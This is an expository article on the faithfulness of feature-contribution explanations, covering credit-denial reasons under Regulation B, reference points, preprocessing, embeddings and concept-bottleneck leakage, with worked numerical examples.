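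Measuring from zero can lead to a reason that neither method supports. Consider someone with 36% utilisation, no missed payments and no credit history, whose score of −1.56 just misses the cutoff. Measured from zero, utilisation contributes +1.44 and the other features nothing. Measured from the average applicant, credit history contributes +1.2 and utilisation only +0.24. Measured from narrowly accepted applicants, credit history contributes +0.8 and utilisation −0.56, because this person uses less of the card limit than those applicants do. A notice that gave utilisation as the reason would follow from an exact list of contributions, but it would lead the applicant to fix the wrong problem.

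Recent changes at the CFPB have left the duty in place. On 12 May 2025 the agency withdrew dozens of guidance documents, including two on denial notices (Federal Register, 2025). *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) made clear, in Shanklin and colleagues' summary, that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to decisions based on complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (CFPB, 2023) addressed whether creditors could pick from a checklist of sample reasons when none accurately described the decision. The withdrawal notice described guidance as generally non-binding and the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The notice did not withdraw Regulation B or the official interpretation.

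In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B through a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July. The agency's summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, describes three main changes. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a practice could count as discriminatory because of its results. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes for particular groups. None of these changes concerns the reasons in a denial notice. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over the changes on 29 October. Theirs is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

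### A bank's procedure

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to find the reasons for a credit refusal. They worked at Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure. The procedure compares a refused applicant with a reference point that the model would accept, and uses baseline Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds among the features. For a linear model without interactions, they derive the formula above, in which a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the refused applicant's value and the reference value.

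Nair and colleagues' method works with any accepted reference point. They report that lenders commonly use values at or near the best available. Suppose the lender in our example used no card debt, no missed payments and 40 years of history as its reference point. The contributions would be +2.8 for utilisation, +1.6 for missed payments and +3.5 for credit history. Credit history, which counted in the applicant's favour when measured from zero, would now be the main reason for refusal. Nair and colleagues think percentiles such as the median are arguably more reasonable.

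They also consider using the accepted point closest to the applicant as the reference, which would show the smallest changes needed for approval. But the boundary between acceptance and refusal comes from an estimated model, so its position is uncertain. The reference would also differ between applicants, which might be hard to explain to customers. A variant finds the closest accepted point by changing only the features that the applicant can realistically improve.

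For a linear score, the closest point on the boundary also depends on the units of the features. The shortest route to the boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so each feature's contribution is proportional to its weight squared. The lending applicant scores 2.5 above the cutoff of −1.6, and missed payments would account for 2.46 of that. The closest point would have about −1.07 missed payments, which is impossible. If the lender recorded utilisation as a fraction instead of a percentage, its weight would be 4 instead of 0.04, and utilisation would account for 2.40 of the 2.5, even though the model's predictions would be identical.

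Nair and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated data for 50,000 credit-card customers, using a neural network constrained so that, for example, more missed payments could never lower the predicted risk. The bank in their example refuses anyone with a default probability above 25%. Their reference point sets each feature to its 75th percentile, with credit age reversed so that higher means riskier. Its default probability is only 1.6%. One refused applicant had a probability of 29.4%. Credit age accounted for about 60% of the gap between this applicant and the reference point, and recent credit inquiries for about 31%.

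The log-odds rise by 3.24, from −4.12 at the reference point to −0.88 for the applicant. The 25% cutoff is at −1.10, so only 0.22 of that rise, about 7%, separates the applicant from approval. The percentages mostly describe the difference between a borderline applicant and a very safe one.

### The case for a reference near the approval boundary

Shanklin and colleagues use this procedure to test their general account of faithfulness. They regard faithfulness as incompletely specified because nobody can judge accuracy until someone has said what the explanation claims. They break a test of faithfulness into three parts:

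- the comparisons, meaning the altered cases on which to run the model;
- the assessment, a rule for judging the model's response to each comparison;
- the aggregation, a way to combine those judgments into one result.

In the infidelity test, for example, these are the random perturbations, the squared gap (negated so that higher is better) and the average. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published tests in this form and show that each rewritten test ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The framework doesn't cover tests that alter or retrain the model.

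Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why tests of faithfulness might disagree. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they might have filled in the same incomplete idea differently, or they might be measuring the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues favour the second. All eight tests judge an explanation by the model's scores, but they define different quantities to compute from them. The choice between tests then depends on what the explanation is for, and in a particular setting, the explanation's form and the rules that govern it can also help to justify a choice.

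For denial notices, these considerations lead them to favour a reference near the approval boundary. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, so it should compare the applicant with the standard for approval. The first official method does this by using applicants who narrowly passed as the reference. The notice's educational purpose also favours a nearby reference, because applicants want to know where they fell short of qualifying, which a comparison with an excellent borrower doesn't show. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their 75th-percentile example doesn't use one.

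The argument from purpose is stronger than the argument from the rules. The rules permit the reference that Shanklin and colleagues prefer but don't require it, because the same official comment also allows the average of all applicants, who may be far from the boundary.

Their other difficulty is how to divide the joint effect of interacting features, such as a short credit history and high utilisation in their example. They see arguments on both sides and leave the question open. The difficulty doesn't arise for an additive score, which has no joint effects.

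Additivity also makes it harmless to combine features into broader reasons. A group's contribution is the sum of its members' contributions, and grouping some features leaves the others unchanged. In Nair and colleagues' neural network, by contrast, grouping other related features raised the contribution of credit age from 1.57 to 1.79 for another refused applicant. Even in an additive model, though, someone has to decide how specific the reason should be. *Conditional Weight of Evidence* points out that a contribution for revolving credit as a whole doesn't tell an applicant whether the problem was high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

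The choice of reference remains, and a rule that it should be near the boundary only narrows it down. For a linear score, any reference point exactly on the boundary gives contributions with the same total, here 2.5, but the boundary contains many different people. Each profile below has a score of −1.6:

| Reference point | Card utilisation | Missed payments | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% utilisation, 2 missed payments, 30 years | 0 | 0 | +2.5 |
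| 7.5% utilisation, 2 missed payments, 5 years | +2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 35% utilisation, 1.5 missed payments, 12 years | +1.4 | +0.4 | +0.7 |

Averaging over real applicants who narrowly passed, as the official comment suggests, selects one point without relying on units or imaginary people. But that average depends on who applies. Suppose the lender's narrowly accepted applicants resembled the last row instead of averaging 50% utilisation, 0.2 missed payments and 8 years of history. Missed payments would then drop from the main reason to the least important one, even though the model, the cutoff and the refused applicant were the same.

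## When the inputs are preprocessed

So far the lending model has received its three features ready-made, but in practice software usually computes them from other data. Card utilisation, for example, is a card balance divided by a credit limit. Software also rescales numbers, turns categories into columns of zeros and ones, and fills in missing entries before a model runs. The freight model that Balfaqih and Arief tested started from six raw inputs, including a shipment's weight and destination country, which preprocessing turned into 47 features.

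The derivation covers the 47 features, but someone asking about a decision is more likely to be thinking of the six raw inputs. Whether exact contributions exist for those inputs depends on the preprocessing.

### Which contributions carry back

Write z₁, z₂, … for the raw inputs, and suppose that each model feature depends on only one of them. Take all the features that come from input i, multiply each by its weight and add the products. The total depends on zᵢ alone, so call it hᵢ(zᵢ). The score is then

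s = b + h₁(z₁) + h₂(z₂) + …

which is an additive model of the raw inputs. Measured from a reference point r, the contribution of input i is hᵢ(zᵢ) − hᵢ(rᵢ), the sum of the contributions of the features made from it. These sums account for the whole score and pass the removal test. If hᵢ is curved, though, the effect of a further change depends on where it starts.

The removal test also shows when this must fail. Take two raw inputs with contributions c₁ and c₂. To pass, moving the first to its reference value must lower the score by c₁, moving the second must lower it by c₂, and moving both must lower it by c₁ + c₂. Together these conditions require

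s(z₁, z₂) = s(z₁, r₂) + s(r₁, z₂) − s(r₁, r₂)

The right-hand side is the sum of a term that depends only on z₁, a term that depends only on z₂, and a constant. So a list of single-input contributions can pass the test for every applicant only if the score is additive in the raw inputs.

A model feature can mix several inputs without breaking the rule, as long as it is a sum of parts that each depend on one input. Software may be stricter. According to *Raw feature transformations* in its documentation, the explanation library Interpret-Community offers explanations of raw inputs for transformations that "operate on a single column".

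### Scaling and units

Standardising a feature means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose utilisation has an average of 30% and a standard deviation of 20 points. Our applicant's 70% becomes (70 − 30) / 20 = 2. The weight becomes 0.04 × 20 = 0.8, because one unit now stands for 20 points. The contribution falls from 2.8 to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the intercept rises by 1.2 to make up the difference.

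If the lender divides utilisation by 100 instead, the value is 0.7, the weight is 4 and the contribution is still 2.8. In general, a feature (x − m) / k needs the weight wk, so its contribution is w(x − m), which depends on the reference point m but not on k. Standardising sets m to the average, so whoever switched it on chose to compare applicants with the average, perhaps without realising it.

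Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, use a change of units to argue against calling linear models interpretable without qualification. In their example, a cancer model gives tumour size a weight of 0.3 per square millimetre and percentage growth a weight of 0.5. In square centimetres the first weight becomes 30, and tumour size looks far more important than growth. This is a good reason not to rank features by their weights. The same tumour contributes the same amount in either unit, so contributions avoid the problem without the common scale that *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* assumes.

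Huber and colleagues also object that a sum of size, shape and growth has no physical meaning. In a logistic regression, each weight converts its feature into log-odds, so the terms share a unit and their sum is meaningful. That doesn't answer the researchers' other question of whether a patient should agree to surgery because of the sum.

The points above apply to a model that is already fitted. Scaling the inputs before fitting can change the model, because many fitting programs penalise large weights. A weight of 4 on utilisation recorded as a fraction has the same effect as a weight of 0.04 on utilisation recorded as a percentage, but the penalty would shrink the effect of the larger weight much more.

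### Categories

A model that multiplies and adds cannot use the word "renter". One-hot coding gives each category its own feature, which is 1 for people in the category and 0 for everyone else. Suppose the lender adds housing to its model. The three versions below give every applicant the same score:

| | Owners' column dropped | Renters' column dropped | All columns kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the intercept | 0 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
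| Weight for renting | 0.5 | – | 1.5 |
| Weight for having a mortgage | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| Weight for owning outright | – | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Multiplying weights by values gives a renter a housing contribution of 0.5, 0 or 1.5, depending on which one-hot column is dropped, if any. Dropping a column makes its category the reference point. Keeping all the columns compares the renter with someone who has no housing status, and the data then cannot determine the individual weights. In every version, renting contributes 0.5 more than owning.

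Standardising the columns changes the reference to the average mix of applicants. If half rent, 30% have a mortgage and 20% own outright, the first version gives our renter +0.25 for renting and −0.06 for not having a mortgage. The total is +0.19, as in the other two versions. The separate entries are exact but odd. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, describe a similar case, where an explanation could count a patient's not smoking twice, once for "smoker = no" being 1 and again for "smoker = yes" being 0. They add up the columns' contributions to estimate the effect of the original category.

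For many models, the sum of the columns' Shapley values differs from the Shapley value of the category. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls adding them "a common misconception". *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021) explains that the two calculations involve different numbers of features. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) shows that treating the columns as a single player gives the category's Shapley value. With a linear score and a fixed reference point, the two calculations agree, because switching all the columns together changes the score by the sum of the separate changes.

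### Bins, logarithms and curves

Binning replaces a number with the range it falls in and codes that range as a category. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) gives the example of the credit-scoring company FICO, which trains logistic regressions on binned values of debt ratio, average account age and number of late payments, and cites interpretability as a reason for choosing this kind of model.

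Suppose our lender adds 0 to the score for utilisation below 30%, 0.9 from 30% to 60%, and 2.0 above 60%. The applicant's contribution is exactly 2.0 when measured from the lowest bin. But cutting utilisation from 70% to 61% would not change the score, while cutting it to 59% would lower the score by 1.1. An applicant who only sees the 2.0 can't tell how far they are from the edge of the bin.

Taking the logarithm of an input makes weight times value depend on the choice of units again. Suppose the model uses the natural logarithm of income with a weight of −0.5. For someone who earns $50,000, weight times value is −5.4 if the lender records income in dollars and −2.0 if it records thousands of dollars. The logarithm is zero when the recorded income is 1, so the implied reference person earns $1 a year if the unit is dollars and $1,000 if it is thousands. Doubling an income lowers the score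 by 0.35 whichever unit the lender uses.

Some models fit a curve by making several features from one input. Splines, for example, do this with polynomial pieces that join smoothly. A simpler model might use 0.06 × utilisation − 0.0002 × utilisation squared. For our applicant, these terms are +4.2 and −0.98. Utilisation can't change while its square stays fixed, so only the total, 3.22, measures the contribution of the applicant's card use.

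Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023) built Pyreal, software that converts explanations back into terms users recognise. For a linear score, such software can add up the contributions of one-hot columns, give a binned number the contribution of its bin, and leave contributions unchanged when it reverses scaling. Leaving them unchanged is correct, but the result is easy to misread. For example, "utilisation 70%: +1.6" puts the raw value beside a contribution measured from the average, without showing the average.

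### Missing values

If an applicant's utilisation is missing, the software might fill in the average of 30%. The contribution is then +1.2 measured from zero, or 0 measured from the average applicant. Both figures are correct for the value the model received, but neither describes the applicant's card use. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) reports that users in satellite monitoring were confused when charts didn't distinguish real readings from filled-in ones, and recommends marking the filled-in ones. Some lenders might also add a feature that is 1 when utilisation is missing. This feature depends on the same raw input, so its contribution can be added to the one shown for utilisation.

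The rule fails when the software estimates the missing value from other inputs. Suppose it estimates a missing utilisation, in percent, as 20 + 15 × missed payments. Our applicant, with two missed payments, gets an estimated utilisation of 50%, which contributes 2.0. Missed payments are still listed as contributing 1.6. But if one of them was a clerical error, correcting it would lower the score by 1.4, because the estimated utilisation would fall too. For an applicant with a recorded utilisation, the same correction would lower the score by only 0.8. The effect of a missed payment therefore depends on whether another input is missing, which is an interaction.

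### Ratios, products and target encoding

Utilisation, like the earlier product of utilisation and missed payments, is a feature that mixes inputs. Suppose our applicant owes $3,500 on a card with a $5,000 limit. Raising the limit to $10,000 would halve utilisation to 35% and lower the score by 1.4. Reducing the balance to $3,000 would lower it by 0.4. Doing both would lower it by 1.6, which is less than the 1.8 the separate changes add up to. The contribution of utilisation is exact, but no pair of contributions for balance and limit fits all three changes.

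The distinction matters to borrowers. Lipton points out that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, without spending less or becoming better able to repay. A line labelled "utilisation" in an explanation doesn't distinguish a higher limit from lower spending.

If the lender used the logarithm of utilisation instead, the balance and the limit would each have an exact contribution, because the logarithm of utilisation is the logarithm of the balance minus the logarithm of the limit. Whether a mixture can be separated therefore depends on how it enters the score.

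Target encoding replaces a category with the average outcome of past cases in that category. A lender might replace an applicant's postcode with the default rate there, say 12%. With a weight of 5, the feature contributes 0.6. Because the feature depends on only one raw input, its contribution can be attributed to the postcode. But if the lender updates its records and the local rate rises to 16%, the contribution becomes 0.8 even though the applicant hasn't moved or missed a payment.

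Automated tools also encode combinations of columns as single features. *Driverless AI Transformations*, the documentation for a commercial machine-learning product, shows a feature whose name lists four columns: a bill amount, education, marriage and sex. A linear model could have an exact contribution for this feature, but there would generally be no exact answer to how much of it came from sex.

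### Principal components

Principal component analysis replaces correlated inputs with a smaller set of weighted sums that keep as much of the variation as possible. Zytek and colleagues class these sums as unreadable unless accompanied by an explanation of their source inputs. But because they are weighted sums, exact contributions for the original inputs are easy to recover.

Suppose the lender standardises its three features and replaces them with one component:

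0.60 × utilisation + 0.64 × missed payments − 0.48 × credit history

If missed payments have a spread of 1 and credit history has a spread of 7 years, our applicant's standardised values are 2, 1.5 and −1. The component is 2.64 and has a weight of 1.5, so it contributes 3.96. Multiplying each term of the component by 1.5 splits this into 1.80 for utilisation, 1.44 for missed payments and 0.72 for credit history, all measured from the average applicant. With several components, an input's weight is calculated by multiplying its weight in each component by that component's weight in the model, then adding the results.

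The recovered weights describe the model exactly, but they are a poor guide to the separate role of each input in past defaults. The proportions in which the component combines the inputs come from how the inputs vary together, and the lender's outcomes determined only the component's coefficient of 1.5.

### Dividing by the length of a document

Text classifiers often start by counting words. They may then multiply each count by a factor that is larger for rarer words, which is ordinary scaling and does no harm. Problems arise when they also divide every number by the document's length (the square root of the sum of the squared numbers) to make long and short documents comparable.

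If a document has two distinct words, which occur 3 and 4 times, its vector of word counts has length √(9 + 16) = 5. The counts are divided by this length, so the model receives 0.6 and 0.8. If the weights are 2 and 0.5, the contributions are 1.2 and 0.4, which add up to 1.6 before the intercept is added.

| Document | Model features | Predicted sum | Actual sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
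| First word deleted | 0, 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Second word deleted | 1.0, 0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Deleting the first word raises the second word's feature from 0.8 to 1.0, although its count is still 4. Deleting the second word raises the score, although the word's contribution was positive. The contribution is correct for a change that holds the other model feature fixed, but no edit to the text makes such a change.

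Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, calculated how much this matters in longer documents. For text, LIME makes its altered versions by deleting random words, which changes the document's length. For a linear classifier, they found that LIME gives each word about 1.36 times its contribution. The extra factor arises because deleting words increases the feature values of those that remain. It is roughly the same for every word, so the ranking doesn't change. Their simulations with a 29-word document agreed closely with the formula.

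The approximation assumes that each word accounts for only a small part of the document's length and that LIME weights nearby and distant deletions equally. The two-word example violates the first assumption, and a short review or a text dominated by one repeated word could too.

### Exact contributions that people cannot read

Lipton's objection to linear models goes beyond features that mix inputs. Heavily engineered features fail decomposability, one of his tests of transparency, which requires every input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. He argues that linear models often need such features to match the accuracy of neural networks, which tend to work on raw or lightly processed data. He reports that in his own research on clinical data, linear models could approach a neural network's performance only by losing decomposability.

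A faithful list of contributions is of little help if the features mean nothing to the people reading it. The arithmetic still holds, but such features undermine the usual reason for choosing a linear model.

Zytek and colleagues saw this happen with social workers deciding which reports of child abuse to investigate. The workers saw risk scores from a linear regression with more than 400 features, along with each feature's contribution. Most of their confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation. The wording was often awkward, as in "role of child is sibling is FALSE". One expert couldn't see why the absence of both parents' dates of birth should lower a child's risk. People had chosen these features by hand and described them in English, so the features met the usual standard for interpretability.

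That standard is vague. In a review of 106 papers that mention interpretable features, Zytek and colleagues found that only 30 gave even a brief definition or measure of interpretability, and only one tested it directly with users. Their own taxonomy separates properties such as being readable, understandable and traceable to raw data. Which properties matter depends on the audience. Developers mostly want to see the features the model uses, while people who make decisions with a model's help, such as the social workers, usually need features described in real-world terms.

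### How binning changes SHAP explanations

Hwang and colleagues tested how much ordinary preprocessing changes SHAP explanations. They used census data from Virginia to predict whether people earned over $50,000 (46,144 people) and whether they had public health insurance (25,524 people). Their models were ensembles of decision trees, not linear models.

One set of experiments binned age in different ways and trained a new model each time. For some people, the importance rank of age moved by as much as 20 places. The income data have only eight raw inputs, so a shift that large is possible only because the ranking counts one-hot columns separately. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell three to five places.

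In other experiments, Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the data that SHAP received. For one person, putting age into 12 equal bins cut its SHAP value from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved it from the most important feature to the fifth. They also searched for bin boundaries that would make age look as unimportant as possible, while requiring the explanations to agree with the model's original decisions at least as often as explanations with equal-width bins did. With two to seven bins, agreement was 89–95% on the income data and 94–97% on the insurance data. Merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero in the insurance data, with 98% agreement.

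*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) shows that, for the standard sampling version of SHAP, explaining a fixed model with a binning step in front of it gives exactly the same result as explaining the original model at the binned values, with a binned background. The explanations in the fixed-model experiments are therefore correct for a person with the binned values, which can differ slightly from the real person's values.

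Patel tested this on 120 people with a model that predicts income. Binning age changed age's typical SHAP value 2.4 to 59 times as much as rerunning SHAP did, but it changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people. The three most important features typically stayed the same. This is a smaller change than a shift of 20 places, but that shift was an extreme case from retrained models, while Patel reports typical changes in a fixed model and counts each category as one feature.

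### Which manipulations affect exact contributions

A lender with a linear model could try the same trick. Suppose it scores our applicant at 70% utilisation but prepares the explanation as if everyone used 40%. Utilisation then contributes nothing relative to the average applicant, and the explanation implies a score of −0.3. That is still above the cutoff of −1.6, so the explanation is consistent with the refusal and would pass Hwang and colleagues' test. But the model's actual score was 0.9, and anyone who can compare the two scores will notice the gap of 1.2. An auditor should therefore check the total as well as the decision.

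Other attacks depend on how post-hoc methods work. Hwang and colleagues describe one, by Dylan Slack and others, in which a classifier is unfair on real data but looks fair on other inputs. SHAP and LIME test a model on artificial cases, so they can miss the unfairness. This attack doesn't work against someone who reads the weights of a linear model, because the same weights apply to real and artificial cases.

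Attacks on the background data can change even exactly computed contributions. In another example from Hwang and colleagues, researchers led by Gabriel Laberge chose a biased sample of background cases to make a protected feature look unimportant. A linear score's contributions are measured from the background average, so a lender could reduce the contribution of our applicant's 70% utilisation to zero by choosing a sample that also averages 70%, and the contributions would still add up exactly.

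Preprocessing also offers a simpler way to hide a feature. A lender could combine age with several harmless inputs, call the result a "stability index" and publish its exact contribution. Even with the weights public, the list of contributions would not include age. An auditor would need the formula for the index as well as the model to discover that age was used.

### Three responses and their costs

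The lender could explain the preprocessing and the model together, as a single function of the raw inputs. Our applicant has a $3,500 balance and a $5,000 limit, and the reference has a $3,000 balance and a $10,000 limit, or 30% utilisation. Starting from the reference, changing the balance to the applicant's adds 0.2 to the score, and then changing the limit adds 1.4. In the other order, the limit adds 1.2 and the balance adds 0.4. The Shapley values are the averages, 0.3 for the balance and 1.3 for the limit, and they add up to the correct total of 1.6. This is useful to the applicant because it shows that the low limit matters more than the debt. But raising only the limit to $10,000 would lower the score by 1.4, not 1.3. The split between balance and limit depends on an averaging rule, and for large pipelines, calculating it may also need the approximations that a linear model was supposed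 to make unnecessary.

Alternatively, the lender could group inputs that are combined in the same feature and report one contribution of 1.6 for the balance and limit together. This stays exact but loses detail, and the groups can get large. If another feature divides the balance by income, the group has to include income too. In a text classifier that divides by document length, the group is the entire document.

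The lender could also restrict preprocessing to steps that act on one input at a time, or to sums of such steps. It would then have exact contributions for every raw input, but it might lose accuracy. Evidence on how much accuracy is mixed. In MIT's *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models*, Zytek reports that retraining the child-welfare model on interpretable features alone caused an "almost negligible" drop in performance. Lipton's clinical example and Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid, where reprocessing the data helped, suggest the loss can be larger.

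Restricting preprocessing is least practical for images. As Mumuni and Mumuni note, individual pixels give no useful clue to a model's decision, so even exact contributions for each pixel would explain little. Linear models for images therefore usually use features that a neural network has computed from many pixels.

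## When the features are learned by another model

A neural network can turn a photograph or a letter into a list of numbers, which a linear layer can then weight and add up. The proof that contributions add up applies to the linear layer, but not to the network that computes the numbers and so determines what each of them means.

### Linear layers on embeddings

Suppose the lender asks applicants to write a short letter about their finances. A language model turns each letter into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and the lender uses these numbers as extra features in its score. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Our applicant's letter gives 3 and 1. With weights of 0.2 and −0.2, the contributions are +0.6 and −0.2, which together raise the score from 0.9 to 1.3.

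These numbers have no names, and another network could encode the same information differently. If it output the sum and difference of the original numbers, our applicant's letter would give 4 and 2. Weights of 0 and 0.2 would produce the same score as before for every applicant, but the contributions would be 0 and +0.4. In general, for any invertible matrix A, replacing the embedding z with Az and the weights w with (Aᵀ)⁻¹w leaves every score unchanged. Unlike a missed payment, the first number of an embedding has no meaning independent of the model.

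The numbers also don't have to correspond to particular words. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) identifies this gap as the source of the earlier trouble with attention. Classic attention assigns weights to intermediate representations, one for each position in the text, but a recurrent network computes those representations and can move information between positions. A large weight at the position of "debt" therefore doesn't show that the word "debt" mattered.

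### Concept bottleneck models

To build a concept bottleneck model, people first label training cases with named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and a network learns to predict those concepts from the raw input. A second model, often linear, then predicts the outcome from the concepts alone. If the network gets a concept wrong, a person can correct it and obtain a new prediction.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train such a model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020:

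- In independent training, the network learns the concepts from people's labels, and the final layer learns to predict outcomes from the same labels.
- In sequential training, the final layer learns from the network's predicted concepts instead.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising λ × concept error + outcome error, where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

Parisini and colleagues call a model "hard" if its parts train independently and it passes on only yes-or-no concepts, and "soft" if its parts train jointly and it passes on probabilities.

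Suppose the lender's network reads the letters and predicts the concept "in steady work", which has a weight of −4 in the final layer. Two applicants both have steady jobs, but the second also writes about gambling debts. The network gives the first a value of 0.95 and the second 0.55. Both values round to "yes", so both predictions count as correct. But the contributions are −3.8 and −2.2, and the difference of 1.6 in log-odds makes the second applicant's odds of default about five times as high. The value labelled "in steady work" also carries information about gambling, a failure known as concept leakage.

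Joint training can reward this leaking. Suppose the second applicant defaulted and would have scored −1 with a concept value of 0.95. Lowering the value to 0.55 raises the score to 0.6. This reduces the outcome error, measured by the negative logarithm used to fit logistic regressions, from 1.31 to 0.44, but raises the concept error from 0.05 to 0.60. For this applicant, leaking reduces the total error whenever λ is below about 1.6.

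Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If a loan officer confirms that the second applicant has a steady job and changes 0.55 to 1, the score falls by 1.8, exactly as the weight implies. The officer meant to record a fact about employment but has also unknowingly deleted the model's evidence about gambling. Parisini and colleagues give a medical example, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the local biopsy concepts records, so the model may learn to encode that information in the tumour grade.

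### Measurements of leakage

Research on leakage goes back to at least 2021. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes the test that earlier studies used. Researchers kept only concepts known to be irrelevant to the task and measured how accurately the model could predict the outcome from them. Any accuracy beyond what the true concepts allow must come from information that the concepts' names don't describe. In one illustration, a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helps predict "male".

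Newer measures use mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Parisini and colleagues' concepts-task leakage score compares what a predicted concept reveals about the outcome with what the true concept reveals:

leakage = max(0, [information in predicted concept − information in true concept] / total uncertainty about the outcome)

If every applicant in a sample had steady work, the true concept would carry no information about default. If the network still gave 0.95 to everyone who repaid and 0.55 to everyone who defaulted, the predicted concept would separate the two groups perfectly, and the leakage would be 1. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) developed another information-based measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate it.

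The most recent measurements come from Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*. They trained three hard and three soft designs on three sets of images and found almost no leakage in the hard ones. (They class a design as hard if it passes on yes-or-no concepts.) The soft designs leaked on every data set. The accuracy of the final predictions shows what the models gained from it:

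| Images | Hard designs | Soft designs | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes. A classifier given the true yes-or-no concepts reached about 12% accuracy, so most of the soft designs' accuracy must come from information missing from the concept labels. A list of concept contributions from such a model would add up exactly to its score but leave out most of the reason for the prediction.

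High concept accuracy can be weak protection against leakage, although Alshami and colleagues suggest that it limits it. In their PartImageNet results, the soft designs leaked despite predicting 98–99% of concepts correctly. The leakage score may also understate the problem because it measures each concept separately, and forty concepts that each leak a little could together identify the class.

A low leakage score can also mean that the model bypasses its bottleneck. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck, 0.108 for the leakiest of four designs and 0.002 for a design called ECBM, each from a single training run. ECBM scores near zero because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

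Hard concepts prevent leakage, but they can still rest on the wrong evidence. Alshami and colleagues tested bird models on synthetic images that replaced one attribute of a bird with another. Both hard and soft designs detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, which is below chance. This suggests that the models had learned which attributes go with which species, so a hard bottleneck may report "red wing" because it has identified a species that usually has red wings. The researchers also measured how much of the evidence for each concept lay inside the part of the image that people had marked for it. The bird models averaged 26–40% with one common method, but 53–68% with another method.

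### Sparse learned features

Labelling concepts is expensive, and a fixed list of concepts may leave out some that the task needs. A sparse autoencoder avoids both problems by learning features without labels. It represents a network's activations as a combination of features from a large set, only a few of which are active for any given input. A linear layer can then use these features, and researchers name them afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate them most.

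The features' names now depend on interpretation after training, and tests of those names can give conflicting results. Alshami and colleagues applied two tests of whether a feature has a single meaning. In the first, a vision-language model described the image regions that activated each feature, and its descriptions varied enough to suggest that most features mixed several meanings. The second test grouped such regions by visual similarity and suggested that most features had one meaning. The researchers prefer the second test, which they designed, partly because it agrees with earlier user studies. That is reasonable, but it means that the evidence for the names really comes from the user studies.

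### FaCT: exact sums through a deep network

Most concept bottlenecks leave the path from the image to the concepts unexplained. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, built image classifiers in which the contributions of the concepts add up exactly to the score for a class, and the contributions of the pixels add up exactly to the activation of each concept.

They did this by combining sparse autoencoders with B-cos layers. An ordinary layer multiplies its input by weights, adds constants and applies a curve. A B-cos layer has no constants. It multiplies the weighted sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights:

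output = (w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1), where w has length 1

Each layer's output is still a weighted sum of its inputs, but the weights depend on those inputs. A stack of such layers reduces to one weighted sum for each image. FaCT places an autoencoder partway through the stack, and the later layers receive only what the autoencoder's concepts can reconstruct.

The exact sum has a different meaning here than in a logistic regression. Suppose a single B-cos unit has B = 2, weights 0.6 and 0.8, and inputs 3 and 4. The input points in the same direction as the weights, so the cosine is 1, and the contributions are 1.8 and 3.2, which add up to the output of 5. Setting the first input to zero lowers the cosine to 0.8 and the output to 2.56, a drop of 2.44, although that input's contribution was 1.8. FaCT's contributions are exact for the given image, but they don't measure how the output would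 change if a concept were missing.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested that separately by deleting concepts in order of their contributions. The class score and overall accuracy both fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by either of two established importance measures. In early layers, part of the drop came from a few concepts that were active in every image, but FaCT's ordering still did better when the researchers left those concepts in place. The contributions are a good guide to which concepts matter, even though they don't give the exact predictions that fixed weights would.

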